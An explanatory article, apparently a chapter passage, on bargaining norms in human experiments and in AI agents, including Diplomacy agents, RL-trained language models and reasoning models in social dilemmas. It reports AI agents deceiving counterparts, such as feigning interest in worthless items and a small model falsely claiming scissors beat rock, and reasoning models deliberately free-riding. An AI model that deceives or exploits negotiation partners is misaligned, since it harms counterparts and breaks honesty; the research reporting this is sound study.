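Norms can also affect how much surplus there is to divide. By Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, when valuations are spread evenly, talking beforehand can't raise the equilibrium of the sealed-bid trade above 84% of the possible gains. People who talk do better than this. *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (Valley, Thompson and colleagues, 2002) found that communication before bidding raised efficiency above the equilibrium level, especially when people met face to face. *Dyadic processes of disclosure and reciprocity in bargaining with communication* (McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman, 2003) compared people who could talk face to face, exchange written messages or not communicate at all before making their offers. It also found that communication helps people outperform the theoretical prediction.

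Valley and colleagues attribute the improvement to pairs agreeing on a single price that reflects both valuations. For example, the buyer who values a good at 0.6 and the seller whose cost is 0.4 do not trade in equilibrium. But if they tell each other their true valuations, they can agree on 0.5, both write it down, and gain 0.1 each.

Once the buyer and seller have agreed on a price, self-interest is enough to make them both write it down, since matching prices form an equilibrium. Honesty matters in the conversation before that. If the buyer claimed to value the good at only 0.5, splitting the difference would give a price of 0.45, and the buyer would gain 0.15. But if the buyer claimed a value of 0.45 and the seller claimed a cost of 0.55, they would conclude that no price suited them both.

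McGinn and colleagues attribute people's success to disclosure and reciprocity, in which one person reveals something and the other responds in kind. Talking can help even when only some people are honest. In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining*, Saran built a model in which a small proportion of traders always reveal their valuations and say they are keen to trade. Including these traders was enough to reconcile the theory with the high efficiency in experiments. The theorem doesn't rule out this efficiency, because it assumes that everyone behaves strategically.

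People are not automatically honest when they bargain. In the experiments in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, people shaded their bids even under rules that made honesty the best strategy whatever the other side did. Fear of retaliation may help keep conversations honest. In *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining*, Boles, Croson and Murnighan (2000) had people play several rounds in which they could mislead each other about private information. Responders were more likely to refuse an offer from a proposer whose lies had been revealed than a similar offer from a truthful one. But being caught had little effect on whether proposers lied again.

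### When each side has its own idea of fairness

When someone refuses an unfair offer in the ultimatum game, both players get nothing. A refusal rate of 16% therefore means that people lose about 16% of the surplus, while two selfish players would lose none. People lose this money because the threat of refusal doesn't always produce an acceptable offer.

Disagreement about what is fair makes such losses more likely, and people tend to favour the standard that suits them. In an experiment by Messick and Sentis, one person had worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten hours. Equal hourly pay would give the second person about $35.70, and equal total pay would give $25. Participants who imagined that they had worked the ten hours thought $35.24 was fair, while those who imagined that the other person had worked them thought $30.29 was fair.

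Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, studied how this kind of bias affects negotiation. They paired 98 business students as plaintiff and defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a road accident. Both students in a pair read the same 27 pages of evidence and knew the other had read them. Each pair had 30 minutes to settle, and each side paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they failed to settle, the defendant had to pay what a judge had awarded on the same evidence, an amount neither student knew. Before negotiating, each student predicted the award and said what settlement would be fair.

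The plaintiff's prediction was on average $6,562 higher than the defendant's in pairs that settled, and $41,800 higher in pairs that did not. Writing about war, Fearon argued that rational parties with the same information would make the same estimate. These students had the same information, but their roles still led them to different estimates.

The researchers also tried to shrink the gap in predictions, to test whether it caused negotiations to fail or only accompanied failure. They asked a random half of the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. One of these 23 pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of the other 26. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had not helped. They expected the other side to be biased but thought they were immune.

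The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Autor (2006), in the lecture slides *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describes a related 1995 experiment in which some people learned which side they were on before reading the evidence and others only afterwards. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated it in a computer laboratory. As in the original, pairs who knew their roles first settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data shifted most of the weight to there being no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still judged the replication successful. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review some evidence from outside the laboratory, a study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania that found the same kind of bias and linked it to strikes.

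*Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining* (Kohnz, 2006) adds this bias to the theory of inequity aversion. In a simplified version, each party believes that its fair share of the total is f, and measures its shortfall from f instead of from one half. It then accepts a share s only if s ≥ 2af/(1 + 2a). For f = 1/2 this is the same threshold as before. If both parties have a = 1, a deal is possible unless each believes it deserves more than 75%. If both have a = 4, that limit falls to about 56%. People who care a great deal about fairness can therefore fail to agree because of a fairly small difference of opinion about what is fair.

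People can also choose standards based on past events. *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining* (2002) reports an experiment in which claims that people had acquired earlier influenced their opening offers, their concessions and whether they reached agreement. However, *The Entitlement Effect in the Ultimatum Game* describes three experiments with more than 1,250 people that failed to support researchers' long-held belief that proposers who earn their role offer less than those who get it by chance.

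Impasses may be more common in life than in experiments. *Negotiation Impasses* (Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla, 2021) reviewed the tasks used in research and found that these tasks push negotiators towards agreement.

### Do people really care about fairness?

Economists disagree about why people make fair offers and refuse unfair ones. Fehr and Schmidt treat fairness as a genuine preference. Others think people bring habits into the laboratory from everyday life, where they meet the same people repeatedly and accepting bad offers leads to more of them. People may also want to look good to the experimenter or the other player, or they may make fair offers only because they fear a refusal.

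The dictator game removes that fear, because the other person has to accept whatever the proposer gives. In one experiment, about 20% of people gave nothing, 60% gave something less than half and 20% gave half. In another, about 40% gave nothing and 40% gave half. Many people therefore share money even when nobody can punish them for keeping it. Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts that everyone will give either nothing or half, so it doesn't account for the gifts in between. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge this, and say that a curved version of the formula would allow for such gifts.

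Bolton and Zwick compared the fear of punishment with the effect of being observed. In their version of the ultimatum game, 30% of outcomes matched the selfish prediction. That share rose to 46% when the experimenters could no longer tell who had done what, and to nearly 100% when responders lost the power to punish. Proposers in this experiment seem to have been fair mainly because they expected unfairness to cost them money, and only partly because they were being observed.

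Responders' refusals are harder to explain as calculation, since a person gains nothing by turning down money from an anonymous stranger they will never meet again. Anger is one possible explanation. Rotemberg (2006), in *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, assumes that people become angry at anyone who fails to show a minimum of concern for others, and argues that this explains the large number of even splits with more plausible assumptions than Fehr and Schmidt need. Responders accept unfair offers more often when they have to wait before deciding, and drunk people refuse them more often than sober people do, which also suggests that emotion plays a part.

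Habit may still determine what makes people angry. Behaviour in the small-scale societies followed local customs of giving, and experiments with 444 people found that their views of what was fair depended considerably on earlier experience. But if refusals were only a habit misapplied to a one-off game, they should disappear with practice, and they seem to do so slowly at best. In a Slovak experiment with ten rounds, about 70% of offers were still between 40% and 50% of the sum. On balance, people seem to refuse because they really dislike unfair treatment, though they learn from those around them what counts as unfair. Much of proposers' generosity depends on expecting such refusals. A selfish bargainer therefore has good reason to offer a third or more to people like this, but would have no such reason with a counterpart known to accept any gain.

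## What happens when agents learn to bargain without learning from people?

Researchers can train a bargainer to accept any gain by rewarding it only for its own payoff. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn higher numerical rewards. In self-play, the agent practises against copies of itself and never sees how people bargain, so any fairness or honesty in its behaviour has to come from the payoffs.

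Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, trained pairs of small neural networks to divide peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent knew how much it valued each item, but not how much the other did. They took turns, and both got nothing if they reached the turn limit without a deal. When the limit was fixed at ten, the agent that moved first could wait until its last turn and make a lopsided offer, which the other had no reason to refuse. Two selfish players would behave the same way in the ultimatum game. Cao and colleagues made the limit random to prevent this.

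Selfish agents that could see each other's proposals learned to bargain reasonably well. They tended to keep the items they valued most and give up the rest, and the two agents did about equally well. They did worse when they could exchange only strings of symbols that had no meaning at the start. Most of their messages repeated a single symbol, and one agent or the other, at random, took everything. Talking helps people trade more efficiently, but these agents earned 75% of the maximum joint reward when they exchanged symbols and 77% when they couldn't communicate at all.

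When the researchers instead rewarded both agents for their combined total, these prosocial agents developed a code in which one told the other what it valued. They reached 99% of the maximum total, compared with 95% without communication. But they were also easy to exploit. A selfish agent that could recognise its partners got 95% to 100% of the most it could earn from the prosocial ones.

Cao and colleagues suspected that selfish agents might learn to communicate if they met repeatedly, because they could then punish lies. Repetition makes cooperation possible, but agents may still fail to learn it.

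### Why independent learners stop cooperating

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) had pairs of agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In each round, each agent loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect (cheat). If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. An agent's strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

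A naive learner adjusts these probabilities in whatever direction would raise its own expected reward if the other agent's strategy stayed the same. Suppose the other agent cooperates with probability p after the learner cooperates and with probability q after the learner defects. Defecting saves the learner 1 in the current round, whatever the other does. Cooperating makes the other more likely to cooperate in the next round, which would be worth 2 to the learner. The experiment weighted each round at 0.96 times the one before, so cooperating pays only if

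0.96 × 2 × (p − q) > 1, which means that p − q > 0.52.

If p and q start as random numbers between 0 and 1, this is true only about 11% of the time, so most learners start to defect more often. An agent that always defects has p = q = 0, which gives its partner no reason to cooperate, so the pair gets stuck in mutual defection. Over 50 training runs, naive learners ended with an average reward of −1.98 a round, almost as bad as constant mutual defection.

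The method that Foerster and colleagues proposed, called LOLA, takes into account that the other agent is learning too. A LOLA agent maximises the reward it would get after the other agent's next learning step:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' strategies, V₁ is the LOLA agent's expected reward, and Δθ₂ is the change the other agent is about to make to its strategy. That change depends on θ₁, because what the other agent learns depends on how the LOLA agent treats it. In the example, the other agent will learn to cooperate if the LOLA agent's p − q is above 0.52. The LOLA agent therefore has a selfish reason to answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection.

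Most pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move. Their average reward was −1.06. A separate comparison paired the two kinds of learner:

| Pairing | First agent's reward per round | Second agent's reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

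A naive agent would gain by switching to LOLA, whichever partner it had. So agents can learn reciprocity from self-interest alone, without any human example, but only if their learning method accounts for the other agent's learning.

This version of LOLA also needs to know the other agent's exact strategy. In a more complex game, two agents collected coins of two colours, and taking a coin of the other agent's colour hurt that agent. LOLA agents with full knowledge of each other took their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to estimate each other's strategies from behaviour, the share fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from taking coins indiscriminately. *COLA* (2022) points out that a LOLA agent also assumes its opponent is a naive learner, even when the opponent is using LOLA too.

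### Cooperating by different standards

The prisoner's dilemma has one obvious way to cooperate. Bargaining usually has several, and agents that learn separately may settle on different ones.

Suppose two companies invest 30 and 70 in a joint venture that will earn a profit of 100. They could split the profit equally or in proportion to what they invested. Each company trains an agent by self-play to follow one of these standards. The two agents then play the demand game, in which both get nothing if their demands are incompatible. The table lists the small investor's payoff first.

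| | Large investor's agent splits equally (asks for 50) | Large investor's agent splits in proportion (asks for 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Small investor's agent splits equally (asks for 50) | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
| Small investor's agent splits in proportion (asks for 30) | 30, 50 | 30, 70 |

Each agent did well in training because its practice partner used the same standard. But if each company chose the standard that favours itself, the agents demand 120 in total and get nothing. If each chose the standard that favours the other company, they leave 20 unclaimed.

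In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in a game where two agents must choose the same option or get nothing. One option gives one agent 4 and the other 1, while the second gives each agent 2. The first has the higher total and the second is more equal, so an impartial observer could defend either. When they paired LOLA agents from separate training runs, the agents cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma but often failed in this game, because different runs had settled on different options even though nobody had given the agents different standards of fairness.

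The researchers also built agents with explicit standards for a more complex coin game. Some aimed for the highest total, while others also tried to limit inequality. On a scale where 1 is the best possible result by one of these standards, pairs with the same standard scored 0.82 and 0.95. Mismatched pairs scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which agent had which standard. A likely reason, also given in the table, is that a mismatch does most harm when each agent's standard favours itself. The agents also sometimes punished behaviour that was fair by the other's standard because they mistook it for defection.

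An agent that accepts both standards, and switches when it notices that the other agent is following a different one, avoids much of this. Making one agent in the worst pairing flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent it was. But a flexible agent always ends up following an inflexible agent's standard, so each company has a reason to make its own agent inflexible, much as Schelling's buyer gains by being unable to concede. These agents knew each other's payoffs, which real negotiators usually don't, so disagreements could be harder to recognise in practice.

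### Diplomacy without human examples

The board game Diplomacy is a much larger test. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player needs 18 to win. All players reveal their orders at the same time. A unit usually needs support from another unit to take a defended position, and players often support each other's attacks. In no-press Diplomacy, players can't send messages, so they can signal their intentions only through their moves.

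Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play, without human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, where there is nobody to cooperate with, DORA beat top human players, averaging a score of 78% after a statistical correction for luck. Its results were different in the seven-player game. There, the researchers compared DORA with SearchBot, an earlier agent based on human games, and with another agent that started from human play before using self-play. They put one agent among six copies of another, so an agent as good as the rest would score about 14.3%.

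| Single agent | The other six | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play agent started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play agent started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did slightly worse than average among SearchBots, while a SearchBot among DORAs got almost nothing. A difference in strength alone doesn't easily explain both results. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that DORA had probably learned a different equilibrium, with its own conventions about who attacks, who gives support and where. An order to support an attack is useless unless it matches the attack exactly, so a player who follows different conventions has trouble finding allies. Two DORAs trained separately by the same method also did badly among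 each other's copies, which supports this explanation.

The agent that started from human play did very well among SearchBots and very badly among DORAs, so human conventions don't seem to be better in themselves. Conventions are useful when the other players share them, and an agent that learns only by playing itself can't learn which ones people use.

### Keeping agents close to human play

Starting from human play isn't enough by itself, because agents tend to drift away from it during self-play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, dealt with this by adding a penalty for departing from human behaviour. They first trained a model to predict the moves that people make. The agent then maximised

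expected score − λ × (distance from the predicted human moves),

where λ sets the size of the penalty and the distance is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the agent does best to choose each move with a probability proportional to h × exp(u/λ), where h is the probability that a person would choose the move and u is the move's expected score.

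Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time. If the moves are equally good, the agent also chooses A 90% of the time, so it follows the human convention when it would gain nothing by breaking it. If B's expected score is 0.1 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent chooses B 23% of the time with λ = 0.1, and almost always with λ = 0.01.

The resulting Diplodocus agents modeled other players as staying close to human play to varying degrees. They used a small λ for their own moves, so they could exploit good opportunities while still predicting what people would do. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, each game had one AI agent and six human players. The two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%, and ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. The margins of error are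 too large to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people. Three expert players judged the agents' games without knowing which agent was which, and all three said they would most like to cooperate with one of the Diplodocus agents.

Full Diplomacy allows private messages, and an agent that learned only from itself would have no reason to use English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) introduced Cicero, which combined a planning system with a language model. Both parts were tied to human behaviour. The language model had learned from messages in human games, and the planner had a penalty like the one in Diplodocus. According to Meta AI's *AI GAMEPLAY* page, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people and sent an average of 130 messages per game. On average, it scored more than twice as much as its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more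 than one game. Meta AI presents honesty as one of Cicero's tactics.

### Training language models on their own payoffs

Language models learn from human text before anyone trains them to negotiate, so they aren't a pure test of bargaining without human norms. Researchers can still use them to test whether training on payoffs erodes those norms.

An early experiment suggested that it might. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, collected 5,808 conversations in which two people divided books, hats and balls. They trained a small neural network to imitate these conversations and found that it compromised too easily. They then used reinforcement learning to raise its score against a fixed copy of the imitator, and let it plan ahead by simulating how a conversation might continue. The table shows both versions' scores against people, out of 10.

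| | Imitation only | With reinforcement learning and planning |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 76.5% | 57.2% |
| Agent's average score in completed deals | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| Agent's average score overall | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Person's average score overall | 5.8 | 4.2 |

The tougher agent got better deals but fewer of them, so it gained nothing on average and its human partners lost. This was partly because the agent had practised on the imitator, which gave in; the two reached a deal 94.4% of the time. People often preferred to walk away with nothing, much as they refuse low offers in the ultimatum game. The agent also learned to pretend to want a worthless item so that it could concede it later. Lewis and colleagues hadn't programmed this tactic, and the people in their data were mostly honest.

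Recent language models also bargain harder after this kind of training. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that small models became more selective about concessions. In haggling over second-hand goods, the share of messages containing phrases such as "final offer" and "firm limit" rose to 13.3%. In negotiations over several issues, the models learned to protect what they valued most and concede what they valued least, which can increase the total surplus as well as the model's share of it. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that captured more than twice as much surplus as far larger models, including GPT-5.4.

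Greed does more damage in a social dilemma than in price haggling. In a social dilemma, each party gains by not cooperating, but all lose if nobody cooperates. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by self-play on three such games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model learned to maximise its own reward, and all ended up playing greedily in all three games.

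The game Trust-and-Split shows how much agents can lose when both demand everything. In each round, two agents divide ten coins, which are worth 10 each to one agent and 1 each to the other. The agents have to talk to find out who values the coins more, and these roles change between rounds. If they always give all the coins to the agent that values them more, each earns 50 a round on average. If both demand everything, they get five coins each, and the average falls to 27.5. By demanding all the coins, the agent with the low value gains only 5, while the other agent loses 50.

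The trained agents earned 27.5. They still told each other the truth about who valued the coins more, but then both demanded everything, so their honesty didn't help. Piche and colleagues did see dishonesty when they trained a small Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that they kept fixed. A round of rock-paper-scissors decided who valued the coins more, and the small model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock. The larger model, which had little time to reason, accepted this and asked for less.

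The researchers then tried Advantage Alignment, a successor to LOLA that needs far less computing power for large models. It encourages an agent to help a partner whose recent actions have benefited it and to work against one whose actions haven't. Agents trained this way earned 41.6 a round when playing each other in Trust-and-Split. When a selfish learner trained against them, it learned to cooperate because cooperating earned it more. But two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and Olmo 3, a model from another family, produced garbled output when the researchers tried the method on it. The method also needs information about both agents' rewards during training, which rival companies may not want to share.

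## Do language models have cooperative norms?

Every model that Piche and colleagues trained on its own payoffs ended up playing greedily. Developers train commercial language models differently, in ways that may push their behaviour in two directions. A model first learns from human text, which contains many examples of sharing and compromise, and then from people's judgements of its answers, which tend to favour helpful and considerate ones. Both should make it agreeable. But developers also train many models to solve hard problems, and a model that treats a game as a problem to solve may work out the self-interested move. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) suggests roughly this explanation for its results but doesn't test it.

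### Reasoning models as free-riders

In a public-goods game, each player decides how much to pay into a common fund. The fund grows, and everyone gets an equal share, including those who paid nothing. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents play 15 rounds. They compared traditional language models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

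Each agent could contribute up to 20 tokens a round, and the researchers multiplied the fund by 1.6. If all seven agents share one fund, each contributed token returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, tokens to the agent that gave it. A selfish agent therefore contributes nothing. But each agent ends the round with 52 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and with 40 if nobody contributes. Both totals include 20 tokens that the agent could not contribute.

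Before contributing, each agent chose one of two groups, each with its own fund. In one group, members could spend their extra tokens on each other after seeing who had contributed what. Spending one token either gave another member one token or took three away. Punishing a free-rider is also a social dilemma, because the punisher spends the token and the whole group benefits. The instructions gave the agents no goal. The human figures in the table come from an earlier experiment that the researchers adapted.

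| Player | Type | Average contribution (out of 20) | Average payoff per round | Chose the group with rewards and punishments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 18.3 | – | 93% (final rounds) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Traditional | 18.7 | 46.8 | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Traditional | 14.9 | 41.4 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Traditional | 14.3 | 45.7 | 98% |
| GPT-4o | Traditional | 13.7 | 48.1 | 98% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 37.0 | 70% |
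| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 41.5 | 100% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 43.7 | 43% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 43.5 | 48% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 39.8 | 28% |

Every traditional model contributed more on average than every reasoning model. The o1-mini agents gave five tokens or fewer 69% of the time, while the traditional models never gave that little. One o1-mini agent explained that the "optimal strategy to maximize personal gain in this setting is to free-ride".

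However, more reasoning doesn't always mean less cooperation in the table. The o3-mini agents contributed more when they reasoned harder, although the high-effort and o1-preview results each come from a single run. High-effort o3-mini also earned less than the 40 tokens that agents get when nobody contributes. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total, so its contributions alone should have brought the average payoff to about 47.5. Rewards only move tokens between members, but a punishment takes one token from the punisher and three from the member punished, so punishment must account for the missing ten tokens. People in the earlier experiment punished more than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite and GPT-4o hardly punished at all.

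Li and Shirado found a similar pattern in one-off games. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player could keep 100 points or give them to a partner, who would receive double. In their public-goods game, four players could contribute to a fund that doubled. They ran each model 100 times in each game, again without giving it a goal.

| Models compared (without and with reasoning) | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public-goods game |
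|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% and 16% | 96% and 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96% and 3% | 100% and 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 3% and 0% | 23% and 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 100% and 96% | 99% and 93% |

GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than reasoning, so the Claude comparison, which turns reasoning on and off in one model, is better evidence of reasoning's effect. Among the comparisons that start with high cooperation, it also shows by far the smallest drop. Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason in steps before choosing, and with 15 steps its cooperation in the public-goods game fell from 96% to 33%. But GPT-4o wrote the steps, and in one trial the last step was to "ensure self-interest", so the wording of the steps may explain some of the fall.

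In repeated public-goods games, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on it, but groups with more o1 agents earned less.

The models also lacked much of the resistance to unfair offers that keeps human proposers generous. In the ultimatum game, GPT-4o would accept 10 points out of 100 on average, o1 would accept 7 and DeepSeek-R1 would accept 22.

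### When cooperation is the better move

In these games, a selfish player earns more by not cooperating, so they can't show whether reasoning makes models less cooperative or just better at pursuing their own payoff. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by adding a harmony game, in which a player earns more by cooperating whatever the partner does. The study tested three older models without built-in reasoning (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) and three newer reasoning models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2). Each model played 20 rounds with scripted partners. The table shows the model's own points.

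| Game and move | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Harmony game, cooperate | 8 | 7 |
| Harmony game, defect | 7 | 3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperate | 5 | 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, defect | 7 | 3 |

Every reasoning model cooperated in every round of the harmony game, while the older models cooperated only about 60% of the time. The older models often copied an uncooperative partner, which might have been sensible in the prisoner's dilemma. Claude 3.5 also wrongly stated that defecting would earn it at least 7 points. If these models misread the payoffs in this easy game, their generosity in harder games may also come partly from misreading.

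In the prisoner's dilemma, the newer models cooperated about as much as the older ones, at rates of 52% to 57%, compared with 43% for GPT-4o and 57% for Claude 3.5. They adapted strongly to their partners, cooperating in 91% of rounds with a generous partner and 18% with an exploitative one. Self-interest could explain most of this, since the game was repeated.

In the last round, when a selfish player has no reason to cooperate, GPT-5.2 always defected against a generous partner. Claude 4.6 always cooperated, giving up two points if the partner also cooperated. Gemini 3 cooperated more often if the partner had a good reputation. Claude's choice is consistent with a norm of reciprocity, but it could also come from a habit formed over the previous 19 rounds.

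Reasoning therefore seems to make models better at finding the move that benefits them most, which is sometimes cooperation. But the newer models also differ from the older ones in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. When the researchers set reasoning effort to the minimum, the newer models still cooperated in the harmony game, with a single exception in one round. Some of the improvement may therefore come from training rather than from how long a model reasons before each move.

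Newer models without reasoning no longer cooperate by default either, at least when told to pursue their own interests. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, told six models to maximise their own points in four one-off social dilemmas. All except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time, including Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched off. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that even models without reasoning now learn from text that reasoning models wrote. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, also found that eight of nine models defected essentially every time in a plain one-off prisoner's dilemma.

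These results suggest that a short instruction can override whatever cooperative tendency a model has. They don't show how a model would behave without one, because a model that defects after being told to maximise its own points is following instructions. In practice, principals are likely to give such instructions, as in the auction experiment where each buyer agent had to maximise its expected payoff. Models given a selfish goal can still cooperate. When Tewolde and colleagues had the models play the same partner repeatedly, the average payoff rose from 7% to 59% of the way from mutual defection to full cooperation.

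### Holding a norm or imitating one

A model that offers an even split in the ultimatum game may hold a norm of fairness, or it may be reproducing what it has read about a famous experiment. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) cites early studies in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 replicated human results in such games, but both explanations predict that. People also learn norms partly by imitation, so a model could still hold a norm it learned from human examples. If it does, its behavior should depend on what the norm is about, such as who gains and who loses, rather than on how closely the situation resembles a familiar one.

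Researchers can test this by changing a game so the familiar answer no longer makes sense. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, gave responders in an ultimatum game 40 points whenever they refused an offer. A responder that cares about its own payoff should refuse anything below 40. Of 12 models, only R1-Distill, the one reasoning model, did so reliably. Qwen3-32B refused offers of 30 or less but accepted 33 and 37, so its threshold was close to the one third that people often insist on in the ordinary game. Bin Tareaf interprets this as a memorised threshold. Qwen3-8B had no threshold and accepted 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40.

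Changing how a game is presented is another way to test for a norm, since a norm about treating others fairly shouldn't depend on the order of the options. Swapping the order of two actions cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points, but this was unusual. Changes in presentation made a clear difference in only 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes in content, such as giving the model a selfish character, did so in 56 of 111.

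Higher stakes also affect some models much more than others. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and multiplied all the penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which doesn't change the best moves. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated between 37% and 45% of the time across all the factors, but Grok 4.20 ranged from 27% to 91%. Grok and Qwen3-235B also cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative, though the reason is unclear from the experiment. People also respond to stakes, usually modestly, but the comparison is loose because the models had nothing real to lose.

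The clearest evidence of imitation, or at least of habit, comes from a game in which cooperation can be pointless. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, gave each of six players 40 units and ten rounds in which to contribute 0, 2 or 4. If the group's contributions fell short of 120, a catastrophe would destroy everyone's remaining units with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20, which leaves each player with 20. If nobody contributes, each player can expect to keep 40(1 − p). Reaching the target is therefore better for the group only when

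20 > 40(1 − p), which simplifies to p > 1/2.

When p is zero, there is no catastrophe to prevent, so a contribution reduces the player's payoff and helps nobody. The table shows what each model contributed in that case when playing with copies of itself. The original instructions called the fund a "climate account" and said the group must reach the target. The neutral version removed such language, and a third version added that only the player's own payoff mattered.

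| Model | Original wording | Neutral wording | Neutral wording plus selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Four of the five models contributed about a fair share or more when doing so benefited neither them nor the other players, so concern for others can't explain it. Most models also didn't adjust their contributions to the size of the risk. When the researchers asked them separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which strategy paid better at low and high risk, but with the original wording they contributed almost the same amount at both. Human groups playing by the same rules reached the target in half of their games when the risk, p, was 0.9, and in none when it was 0.1.

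Even an unthinking habit can help agents that share it, as the conventions in Diplomacy do. Groups of six Gemini agents reached the target in every game. But Qwen3 usually stopped contributing in the last round, and when one Qwen3 agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

Newer and more capable models may behave differently. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 in a simulation where models earned credits to pay their running costs. To separate concern for others from concern for reputation, it compared choices that stayed private with choices that future partners would see. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 gave away more when future partners would see it, so part of their generosity was strategic. Claude Fable 5.1 valued a credit for almost any other model as highly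 as one for itself, and accepted its own shutdown so that another model could continue, though it was less protective of a model that spent spare credits on video games. Making its choices public changed little.

Fable's behaviour is the best evidence here of cooperation that doesn't depend on a selfish reason, but it still depended on framing. When the researchers said they would score each model by its average credits over many runs, Fable began to favour copies of itself over other models. Perrault and Wilder warn that present models' dispositions shift easily with context, and that such an artificial setting may not predict behaviour elsewhere. Fable was also giving away its own credits, whereas an equally generous agent in a negotiation would be giving away its principal's money.

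## Do AI agents reach worse deals than people in the same negotiation?

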